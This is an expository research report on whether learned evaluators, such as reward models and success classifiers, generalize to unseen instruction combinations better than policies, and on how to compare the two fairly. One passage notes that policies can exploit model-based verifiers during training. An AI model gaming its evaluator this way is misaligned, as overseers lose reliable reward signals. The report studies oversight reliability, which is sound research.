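# Do learned evaluators generalize to new instruction combinations better than the policies they supervise?

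## What does it mean for an evaluator or a policy to handle a new combination of instructions?

AI systems that follow instructions often contain a policy, which is trained to carry out instructions, and a learned evaluator, which is trained to judge whether the policy succeeded. Both are trained on a limited set of instructions and then given new ones that combine familiar words in new ways. Some researchers expect the evaluator to handle these new combinations better than the policy, but few experiments have compared the two directly.

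A grid world is a simulated floor of square cells, some of which contain coloured objects. Suppose an agent in one has learned from examples of "go to the red ball" and "go to the blue key", and now receives the instruction "go to the red key" in a room with a red key, a red ball and a blue key. The policy has to identify the red key, find a route to it, and produce the turns and steps that bring the agent in front of it. The success classifier, an evaluator that gives a yes-or-no verdict, receives the instruction and the agent's final position. It has to accept a position in front of the red key and reject one in front of the red ball or the blue key. Both models must combine "red" with "key", but only the policy must also find and follow a route.

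Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, ran nearly this test on an eight-by-eight grid, withholding certain pairs of colour and object from training. They explain that the test is hard because a network can learn to match the whole phrase "red ball" to red balls without learning what either word contributes. With only the two training instructions above, no learner could do better, because every red target would have been a ball and "red" could equally have meant "round". A fair test therefore shows each word with several partners (red boxes, green keys) and withholds one pairing.

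### Policies and the evaluators that supervise them

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a function that maps the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. Papers on language models often call the policy a generator, since its actions are words and its outcome is an answer. A learned evaluator is any trained model that scores whether an outcome or answer satisfies an instruction; some papers call it a verifier.

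A success classifier is an evaluator that gives a yes-or-no answer. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) describes one that takes a robot's initial state, its current state and an instruction, and predicts whether the change between the two states satisfies the instruction. A reward model is an evaluator whose score trains a policy or selects among its outputs. A model judge is a language or vision-language model that developers prompt or train to assess another model's output.

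These terms overlap. The vision-language model released in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is both a model judge and a success classifier, because it takes a task instruction and ten frames of a robot's attempt and returns probabilities of success and failure. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) over 268 held-out attempts, all by one model of robot. That is a good score on new attempts, but the test does not isolate new combinations of words. Readers can easily confuse these two kinds of generalization when a paper reports that an evaluator "generalizes".

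An evaluator can supervise a policy by supplying its training reward. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduces AGILE, a system that does this with a learned reward model, so nobody has to write a reward function by hand. The reward model D takes an instruction c and a state s, and outputs the probability that s is a goal state for c. At every step the policy receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize this reward. The reward model trains alongside the policy, with example goal states as positives and states from the policy's own attempts as negatives.

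The evaluator can also choose among the policy's outputs without changing the policy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 robot verifiers, describes systems that generate several candidate actions, score each one and execute the one with the highest score. An evaluator needs to be more reliable when it provides a training reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever cases the evaluator scores wrongly.

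### Kinds of held-out test

Compositional generalization means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines this condition precisely. Each type of instruction consists of primitives, which are the smallest meaningful parts, and a rule that combines them. Every primitive and every rule in the test must have appeared in training, but no type of instruction may appear in both training and the test. In the grid-world example, "red" and "key" are primitives, the rule attaches a colour to an object, and "red key" is the held-out combination. The definition applies equally to a policy's actions and an evaluator's verdicts.

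Researchers hold out combinations in several ways, and the choice greatly affects the score. The most common way is to withhold a random share of the instructions. Lake and Baroni (2018) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right", each paired with the correct sequence of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, their best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly.

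A stricter test withholds a pair of attributes. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which moves SCAN-like commands into a grid world of coloured shapes. In one of its tests, red squares appear in the training scenes but are never the target. In another, yellow squares are targets in training, but the instructions never mention their colour. The baseline policy produced the exact action sequence in 97.7% of cases on gSCAN's random split, 55.0% on yellow squares (with wide variation between training runs) and 23.5% on red squares.

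Other tests withhold a particular pairing of verb and adverb from training. The gSCAN training data include more than 65,000 examples of "pull" and as many of "while spinning", but never the two together. The baseline scored 22.7% on that combination. Tests can also vary length, using familiar parts and rules in commands that require more actions than any in training. When Lake and Baroni trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 to 48, their best network scored 20.8%. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reserves "systematicity" for recombining words that never appeared together in training, and treats the open-ended growth of expressions as a related property, productivity.

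Some papers also test new words, which doesn't test composition. If "mauve" never occurred in training, the agent can't identify the mauve key, however well it combines the words it knows. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark for models that match images with captions, therefore separates captions that combine known parts in new ways ("unseen compounds") from captions that contain a new part ("unseen atoms").

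It can be hard to tell a test of new combinations from a test of new words. In Lake and Baroni's best-known test, the network saw "jump" in about a tenth of all training presentations, but always by itself. It also saw other verbs in commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". It then had to carry out "jump twice" and the other composed commands containing "jump". The best network got 1.2% right, which is a failure of composition, since the word itself was not new. The gSCAN test of "cautiously" is harder to classify, because the policy sees the adverb in as few as one example and may not have learned what it means.

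Large pretrained models also make it harder to tell what counts as handling a new combination. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) requires a detector trained on "lift a rubber duck" to also work for "lift a toy duck object". A model can pass that test by using vocabulary it learned in pretraining, without recombining anything.

Withholding a random share of instructions is the easiest of these tests because most of the parts of the withheld instructions remain in training. In Lake and Baroni's example, the network had never seen the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", but each half occurred 83 times in training as part of other commands. Even when they cut training to about 4% of the commands, the network still got about 93% right. gSCAN's random split is easier still, because every test instruction also occurs in training and only the grid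 layout is new. Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE on "unseen instructions" by withholding a random 10% of 990, so a good score there is only modest evidence that AGILE can handle new combinations.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports the same difficulty in SmolVLA, a larger policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the remaining two at test time. Success fell from 44% on the trained pairings of object and region to zero on the held-out ones.

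### What the evaluator sees

An outcome evaluator receives only the final state or answer, while a trajectory evaluator receives the whole course of action, including how it was carried out. Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately made AGILE's reward model an outcome evaluator so that it would learn "what" to achieve and leave "how" to the policy.

For some instructions, an evaluator cannot judge success from the final state alone. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "pick up a box in front of you". The phrase refers to where the box stood when the agent started, which the last observation no longer shows, so the paper's evaluator processes the full trajectory. Adverbs raise the same problem. An agent that pulls a square while spinning leaves it in the same place as an agent that just pulls it. An evaluator that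 sees only the final state therefore cannot be tested on gSCAN's verb-with-adverb combinations, and any advantage it shows over a policy on colours and shapes does not extend to adverbs.

The distinction matters just as much for model judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

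Outcome checks are still common. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the standard rule for conversational agents, which counts a task as solved if the world ends in a predefined target state. The paper acknowledges that this rule does not measure efficiency or interaction quality.

### Learned evaluators and programmed checkers

Many checkers involve no learning. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a grid world with a small artificial subset of English that can express about 2.48 × 10^19 instructions. A program checks whether the agent's actions achieved the goal. It can check "go to the red key" even if no one has ever used the phrase, because its designers coded the rule for combining colours and objects. Its success reflects the designers' grammar, so it is not evidence about a neural network that has to infer the rule from examples.

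The same caution applies to language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts their verifiers into answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a reference by fixed rules; execution-based checkers, which run the response (for example, unit tests for a program or the Lean proof checker for a proof); and model-based verifiers. Only model-based verifiers are learned evaluators as this report uses the term. When a coding model improves by practising against unit tests, this shows that a good checker is useful, but not whether a learned judge could replace that checker.

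Programmed and learned checkers also fail in different ways. In mathematical reasoning, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers, especially from stronger policies. Model-based verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier for a policy to exploit during training.

Developers use learned evaluators largely because programmed tests need information they don't have. A test of whether the cup is on the shelf needs the cup's exact position, which, as Wan and colleagues note, is available in a simulator but can only be estimated from a camera. Systems in which a language model writes the checking code fall in between. Running the code involves no learning, but a learned model combined the parts of the instruction when it wrote the check, so for this question it counts as a learned evaluator.

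### The claim in two forms

Bahdanau and colleagues base AGILE on the intuition that knowledge of how instructions define goals "should generalize more strongly" than knowledge of the behaviour needed to reach them. For new combinations of instructions, this can be read as a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that whenever an evaluator and a policy learn from the same instructions, the evaluator's performance drops less on held-out combinations, whatever the task or the kind of split. A single sound counterexample would refute it. The weak claim is that the evaluator's performance drops less under stated conditions, for instance when the final state is enough to judge success and each word has appeared in training with several other words. Those conditions have to be fixed in advance, since otherwise the weak claim would fit any result.

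Both forms concern how much accuracy drops between trained and held-out combinations, not how high it is overall. Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls from 90% on trained combinations to 60% on held-out ones, while the policy's falls from 50% to 45%. The evaluator is still more accurate, but it generalizes worse because it lost 30 points and the policy lost only 5.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, and it often relies on a learned evaluator. Leike and colleagues base their version on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. New tasks will often combine familiar requirements in ways that training did not cover. On those tasks, the assumption helps only if the evaluator still judges reliably where the policy fails.

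## Why might judging generalize better than doing?

Researchers have given several reasons to expect a learned evaluator to generalize beyond its training data better than a policy does. Most concern new layouts, scarce data or computing time, and each needs further argument before it applies to new combinations of familiar words.

### The goal stays the same while the route changes

When the red key moves to another corner of the room, the agent needs different turns and steps to reach it, but success still means ending up in front of a red key. An evaluator can therefore apply one rule in every room, while a policy has to produce different actions in each. Bahdanau and colleagues designed AGILE around this difference between "what" and "how".

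The argument goes back to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell studied this problem because they regarded the reward function, rather than the policy, as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). If a robot's motor becomes slightly less precise, its learned movements may fail, but the reward function still describes the goal, and engineers can use reinforcement learning to find a new policy. The argument thus allows retraining in the new setting, which a policy doesn't get when it has to follow a new instruction at once.

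Ng and Russell identified the main weakness themselves. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem they called degeneracy. For an environment with finitely many states, as The Gradient explains, they proved that always taking action 1 is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every other action a. R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, so behaviour alone can't rule it out. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb, such as preferring small rewards and rewards that clearly separate the best action from the next best. The claim about transfer is plausible for the true reward function, but a learner has to pick one candidate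 out of many.

The condition also contains the transition probabilities, so the set of rewards that fit depends on how the training environment behaves. Suppose a step forward always moves the agent one cell during training. No agent ever slips, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward for slipping sideways, and the learned reward might favour slipping on a wet floor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this for methods that cannot distinguish rewards with the same average over an action's possible outcomes. If the new environment behaves differently in enough states, the training data put essentially no constraint on the learned reward there.

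*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, under the standard models of how behaviour reflects reward, transfer to new starting states is trivial to guarantee, but no guarantee is possible for arbitrary new dynamics. Starting on a new square in a familiar room changes only the starting state, but a new wall changes what a step forward does, so it changes the dynamics unless the model treats the layout as part of the state. Even the guarantee for new starting states assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, including those in rooms it has never visited.

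Practical methods have a similar problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and its output serves as the reward. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) argues that this reward depends on the training dynamics and the training policy, so it includes part of the "how". Human demonstrators add another source of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inferring reward from behaviour requires a model of how people's actions reflect their preferences, and that such a model will always be partly wrong.

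A success classifier trained on labelled outcomes avoids some of this, since the labels identify states that satisfy an instruction. But a new combination of words is a different kind of change from a new layout. Suppose a policy identifies the right object 95% of the time on trained combinations and 60% of the time on held-out ones, and reaches the object it has identified 90% of the time in both cases. Its success rate falls from 85.5% to 54%. If an evaluator identifies objects equally well, its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, so both keep 63% of their original performance. The evaluator generalizes better only if it learns to combine "red" with "key" better than the policy does, or if the policy's route-finding also depends on the wording, for instance because it learned a separate routine for each phrase.

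### An evaluator may need less data than a policy

An evaluator might learn such combinations better if judging takes fewer examples to learn than acting. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar idea to explain a puzzle about language models. Developers often start from preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. They can train the policy directly on these pairs ("offline"), for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), or they can train a reward model on the pairs and then train the policy on its own answers, as ranked or scored by that reward model ("online"). Online training usually produces better policies, even though the reward model holds no information about people's preferences beyond what the pairs and the starting model already contain, and the policy's own answers add none.

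Swamy and colleagues first prove that under one condition the detour through a reward model makes no difference. A reward model r scores a whole answer ξ. In the usual model of preferences, the probability that people prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂ is σ(r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A policy π also defines a score, which is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer:

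r_π(ξ) = Σ log π(a_h | s_h)

Here a_h is the next token and s_h is the text so far. The condition R = R(Π) means that the available reward models can express exactly the same scores as the available policies. Both methods then choose the best-fitting member of the same set. The policy that maximizes r_π plus a bonus for randomness is π itself, so online training ends with the policy that offline training would have found. The proof assumes perfect optimization and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Another theorem extends the result to training with such a penalty, under further assumptions.

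Real training comes close to this condition, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer. Swamy and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of small open language models, which they trained to summarize forum posts. Offline and online training used the same preference data, starting model and loss function. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones.

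The 1.4-billion-parameter offline policy in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* won 49.7% of these comparisons, or 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Online training from the same starting model reached 56.1%, and online training on top of the offline policy reached 59.3%. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9% offline and 60.8% online.

The researchers tested several explanations for this gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimization easier. Online training still lifted the offline policy from 56.8% to 65.2% on a narrow dataset with answers drawn from a single policy, where the gap should have shrunk if reward models made better use of varied data. Both methods used the same penalty for straying from the starting model, so the researchers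 could not attribute the whole gap to offline policies straying too far.

One experiment tested whether reward models generalize better than policies to unfamiliar answers. It used trained policies as evaluators, scoring each answer by the probability the policy gave it. On held-out preference pairs, the ordinary reward model had a validation likelihood (a measure of how well it predicted people's choices) of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a policy trained without the penalty and 0.526 for a DPO policy. The ranking was the same when each evaluator had to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. The held-out scores show that the reward model was already better on familiar data, but its better generalization still needed an explanation. The unfamiliar answers were summaries from a different source, and the experiment did not isolate new combinations of requirements.

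Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that an evaluator is simpler to learn than a policy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. Training a reward model therefore tends to produce a fairly simple evaluator. The online stage searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple evaluator, whereas offline training has to search among all policies.

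They illustrate the difference with a maze. A learner can judge routes using only examples in which people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall over routes that don't. To navigate the maze, it needs to know the best direction from every cell. Similarly, a language model choosing its next token has to consider every way the answer could continue, while an evaluator scores only the finished answer.

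Further experiments fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's own size. The advantage of online training nearly disappeared on two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. It raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Online training also brought no improvement when the researchers scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words match a reference summary in the right order. The score was 0.352 online and 0.354 offline. The learned reward model could not see the references, so a perfect one would have had to memorize the reference for every post, and a policy that had memorized the same references could have copied them out.

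The argument is weakest where it assumes that the evaluator is simpler than the policy. When both models use the same network, there are as many possible evaluators as possible policies, so the argument depends on the network's bias towards simple functions. Researchers have several competing explanations for this bias. Swamy and colleagues also expect the evaluator's advantage to vanish with unlimited data, because the data would then determine the right policy everywhere.

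Needing less data also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will handle new combinations, because the simplest evaluator that fits the training data may take a shortcut. If every red object in training was a ball, an evaluator that checks only for red would be simpler than one that checks both color and shape, and it would accept a red box for "red ball".

A related theorem links the evaluator's advantage to how much correct solutions vary. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the theorem, which Setlur and colleagues proved for learning from n expert examples. The shortfall of a policy that imitates the experts shrinks no faster than σₑ/√n, where σₑ measures how much the experts' solutions to the same problem differ. A trained verifier's error shrinks at about H/n, where H is the number of steps in the task. With 100 times as much data, the verifier's bound falls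 by a factor of about 100 and the policy's by a factor of only 10. If every expert solves the problem the same way, σₑ is zero and the theorem does not imply that the policy learns more slowly.

Li and colleagues applied this idea to a robot that has to open closed objects without knowing in advance how they move. A policy that took earlier attempts into account failed on 20% of simulated test objects. When a policy without this history proposed several actions and a verifier with the history chose among them, the failure rate was 2%. This improvement does not show that the verifier generalizes better than the policy, because adding a verifier can help even when it is no more reliable than the policy. Li and colleagues calculate that if a policy and a verifier are each right 90% of the time and err independently, choosing between just two proposals cuts the failure rate from 10% to about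 3%.

### Checking a solution can be cheaper than finding it

Checking a completed Sudoku takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes, but filling in a large one may take a long search. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, as Swamy and colleagues note, some problems must have simpler verifiers than generators.

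A check that is quick to compute can still be hard to learn. A combination lock checks a four-digit code with four comparisons, but a person who has seen it reject a few hundred codes can't tell which code will open it. Similarly, a program that has the reference summary can compute ROUGE-L quickly, but the reward model had to predict the score without the reference.

A learned checker may also fail on new combinations even when the check itself is easy to compute. A program that tests colour and shape separately works for every pairing, but a trained network may have learned only to match whole phrases, the risk that Spilsbury and Ilin describe. The difference between P and NP matters little in simple grid worlds, since a computer can quickly find the shortest route to a known square. If evaluators do better than policies there, the reason must lie in what the two networks learned.

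### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Researchers call it a "generation-verification gap" when a model checks answers better than it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A computational gap exists because finding a solution takes more work than checking it. A factual gap exists when a model recognizes facts better than it recalls them. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can prefer better writing than it can produce.

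One statistical argument, made about recalling facts, is that learning to separate right answers from wrong ones is generally easier than learning the full distribution of questions and answers. Swamy and colleagues also make a statistical argument, but about judging whole summaries. A gap in recalling facts is therefore weak evidence for a gap in following instructions.

Davidson and colleagues measured only the factual kind. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked the models to produce the answer, to accept a correct answer and to reject a wrong one. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and most closed the gap with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation of the original facts collapsed,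 while verification declined more slowly.

Verification did worse when a fact changed. After training on a new answer, the models gave that answer instead of the old one, but they accepted both when asked to verify. An evaluator like this would approve outdated answers that the policy no longer gives.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in larger commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Random guessing would get half of the verification questions right but almost none of the scores, so the raw percentages exaggerate the gap. The experiments used only single facts, to separate recall from reasoning, so they did not test whether a model can verify a new combination of facts it knows.

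### When theory predicts no advantage

The theoretical case for an evaluator's advantage is weakest when each instruction has only one correct output, as in SCAN. A perfect evaluator then contains enough information to identify that output, and comparing a candidate with a perfect policy's output is enough to evaluate it. The variety term σₑ in Setlur and colleagues' theorem is also zero in this case. An imperfect evaluator may still do better than an imperfect policy, because one visible mistake is enough to reject a long sequence. The invented facts also had single correct answers, and the models still recognized those answers before they could produce them.

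The advantage should also disappear when the criterion for success is as complicated as the task. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the evaluator had to know the reference summary, which was all the policy needed to know. Instructions about how to perform an action come close to this. To judge whether an agent pulled a square while spinning, an evaluator has to know which turns count as spinning and where they belong in the sequence, which is most of what the policy has to learn.

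An evaluator that takes the same shortcuts as the policy has no advantage. If both networks learned "red ball" as a single unit, both are likely to mishandle "red key". Such shared errors are more likely when both models start from the same network and train on the same data. They also reduce the benefit of choosing among several proposals. Li and colleagues' figure of 3% assumes that the policy and the verifier err independently. If the verifier approves every wrong action the policy proposes, the failure rate is at least 10%, however many proposals the policy makes.

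## How can an evaluator and a policy be compared fairly?

Suppose a success classifier is right 95% of the time on held-out combinations, while the policy completes 36% of the same instructions. Two models that handle the new combinations equally well could produce these figures, because the policy has to make many correct decisions in a row and the classifier makes only one. The classifier can also get half of its answers right by guessing, and its score depends heavily on which wrong outcomes it has to reject.

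### One verdict against twenty steps

Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy must make 20 independent decisions correctly to carry out an instruction. On trained combinations, each decision is correct with probability 0.98, so the policy succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. On held-out combinations, the probability per decision falls to 0.95, and the success rate falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An evaluator with the same accuracy per decision makes only one decision, so its success rate falls from 98% to 95%. The policy loses 31 points and the evaluator loses 3, although their accuracy per decision fell by the same amount, because the policy's errors compound.

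The steps in a real task are rarely independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from mistakes and one error can make others more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from a manual review of failed runs, that earlier errors contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on one agent benchmark and 48% on another. When errors cluster this way, more attempts can finish without an error than the formula predicts.

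*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors compound in mathematics. Mathematicians graded every step of solutions to recent olympiad problems from three language models. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of 72 solutions (5.6%) entirely right. If errors had been independent across steps, a solution of average length, about nine steps, would have been entirely right less than 1% of the time. The graders counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, which helps to explain why errors clustered in the same solutions.

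Errors did not compound in the same way when GPT-5 judged whole solutions. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on individual steps and 89.7% on whole solutions. A verifier rejects a flawed solution if it flags any step, even the wrong one, so many of its mistakes about steps don't change the final verdict.

### Chance levels and base rates

A coin toss gets 50% of yes-or-no verdicts right, while a policy that chooses at random among four actions would produce a particular 20-step sequence about once in a trillion attempts. An evaluator's chance level also depends on the format. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to find the best of five programs, which a random choice does 20% of the time.

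In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct for guessing by adding the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected, then subtracting 100. An evaluator that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. They asked 19 language models to write checking programs for 222 agent tasks. The programs written by the best model, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, was 81%, but their corrected score was about 62.

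Ignoring chance agreement can make an evaluator look skilled when it isn't. Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps each model solved correctly with the share it verified correctly in its own solutions, and the verification rate was consistently higher. But a verifier that marks every step correct agrees with the graders on exactly the steps the model solved, so its verification rate equals the model's solving rate even though it checks nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled most steps correct, whichever model had written them.

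The choice of correction for guessing can even reverse a result. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of a set of factual questions that each have many possible answers. As a verifier, it accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%, 35 points above its accuracy as a generator. With the formula from *VerifierBench*, verification scores 70 and the lead shrinks to 20 points. Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy of always guessing the likelier verdict but do not rescale the result. Verification then scores 35, which is below generation, because even a perfect verifier could score only 50. The *VerifierBench* formula, which does rescale, is fairer here because its scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfection, as the generator's nearly do.

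Using the same problems for both tasks makes the comparison fairer, but a model can still score well on valid proofs by accepting most proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on proving 31 doctoral-level problems and on judging 91 proofs of the same problems. A verdict counted only if the model's reasons also agreed with those of experts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 62.1% of the problems, accepted 53.3% of valid proofs and rejected 63.7% of invalid ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b proved only 5.7% of the problems, accepted 95.9% of valid proofs and rejected 32.5% of invalid ones. Its higher score on valid proofs does not show better judgment, because it accepted most proofs. Across 11 models, skill at proving correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but only weakly with a combined verification score (0.21).

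An evaluator's usefulness also depends on how often the policy succeeds, called the base rate. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, and a classifier accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts on average 47.5 of the 50 successes and 47.5 of the 950 failures, so only half of the attempts it accepts are successes. Its overall accuracy is 95%, the same as that of a classifier that rejects everything. If half of the attempts had succeeded, 95% of those it accepted would have been successes. So when a policy does worse on held-out combinations, the evaluator's acceptances become less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same.

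*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two models' scores in a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all the policy's answers that are correct. This is how much the policy would improve if it could keep trying until the evaluator accepted an answer. In the example above, the gain is 45 points whether 5% or 50% of attempts succeed. In tests of 21 trained models on nine benchmarks, better problem-solvers were more accurate verifiers, but they gained no more from checking their own answers, partly because they accepted more of their own wrong ones.

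This kind of gain is useful to someone building a system, but it mixes the policy's performance with the evaluator's. To compare how well the two generalize, researchers need to report separately how often the evaluator accepts successes and how often it rejects failures. A change in the policy's success rate alone doesn't affect either figure, but a change in the kind of failure does.

### Which failures the evaluator has to reject

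If researchers pick wrong final positions at random for the instruction "go to the red key", the agent will face an empty square in most of them, and an evaluator can reject those without using the words "red" or "key". Suppose an evaluator ignores colour on held-out combinations and accepts any key. In a test where the agent faces nothing in 90% of the wrong positions, a red ball in 5% and a blue key in 5%, the evaluator rejects 95% of them. In a test where the agent faces the red ball in half and the blue key in the other half, it rejects only 50%. If it also accepts every correct position, its balanced accuracy is 97.5% in the first test and 75% in the second.

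The red ball and the blue key are near misses, because each differs from the goal, a red key, in one attribute. A test needs both, because an evaluator that ignores colour fails only on the blue key, and one that ignores shape fails only on the red ball. Near misses matter in language too. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London".

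Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, measured how much this choice matters. They had vision-language models watch videos of objects hidden under shuffled cups, or of switches changing position, and score correct and incorrect descriptions of what happened. Some incorrect descriptions had a visibly wrong starting position. Others started and ended correctly but were wrong in between. In the six combinations of model and task that met the study's criteria, the correct description scored higher in 85% to 96% of comparisons with a visibly wrong start, but in only 46% to 58% of those with an error in the middle (guessing would give 50%).

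The wrong test can also lead developers to choose the wrong evaluator. On ordinary videos, Weng and Huang compared models on statements denying that an event happened and on statements that got a detail of the event wrong. Choosing a model by its score on the denials lowered accuracy on the wrong details by 8.9 points. Yet the evaluator would mostly face wrong details, which made up 73 of 100 hand-checked errors by a model answering questions about the videos, while only 3 were denials. InternVL, the model that did best on denials, scored 86.5% on them with the video and 74.6% without it, so it could reject many from their wording alone.

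Researchers can create near misses from successful attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) pairs recordings of successful robot tasks with different instructions, and cuts other recordings short so that they show only partial progress. But a successful attempt may also satisfy its new instruction. For example, an agent in front of a red key has also fulfilled "go to a key". *CounterAlign* (2026), which uses relabelled demonstrations to train robot policies, therefore treats some of these pairs as unlabelled data that may contain successes. In a grid world, a program can check whether each attempt satisfies its new instruction.

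The correct examples need variety too. A policy needs to find only one valid solution, but an evaluator has to accept all of them. Most of the wrong rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from checking programs that rejected every solution to a task. A fair grid-world test would therefore include agents that approach the red key from different sides and by different routes.

### Three comparisons that papers run together

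In a zero-shot comparison, researchers train the evaluator and the policy, then test both on the same held-out instruction combinations without further training. Of the three designs, only this one directly tests whether an evaluator generalizes better than a policy.

Other experiments compare an unchanged policy with one that has practised the new instructions using the evaluator's reward, a step called re-optimization. This design tests whether the learned reward is good enough to train on. The retrained policy has had extra practice, so its better performance does not show that the evaluator generalized better. Suppose an evaluator recognizes only half of the successes on "go to the red key" but never accepts a failure. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, yet a policy that receives a reward after half of its successes can still learn the task.

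In the selection design, the policy produces several answers and the evaluator chooses one. Researchers then compare the chosen answers with the policy's single answers. If the chosen answers are better, the evaluator has added useful information, but this does not show that it generalizes better than the policy. The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' robot experiment.

Some of these differences are easy to miss because papers define "generation-verification gap" differently. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls the gap positive when selected answers are more accurate than single answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one correct answer, minus the share for which the system selects a correct answer. A better evaluator therefore increases the gap under the first definition and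 reduces it under the second.

Weng and Huang's results illustrate both definitions of the gap. A model's first answer about a video was correct 44% of the time, and at least one of its five answers was correct about 72% of the time. When Qwen3-VL chose among the five, accuracy was about 53%, which is about 9 points above the accuracy of the first answer and 19 points below the 72% that a perfect choice would reach. When InternVL chose, accuracy was about 48%, and the gaps were about 4 and 24 points.

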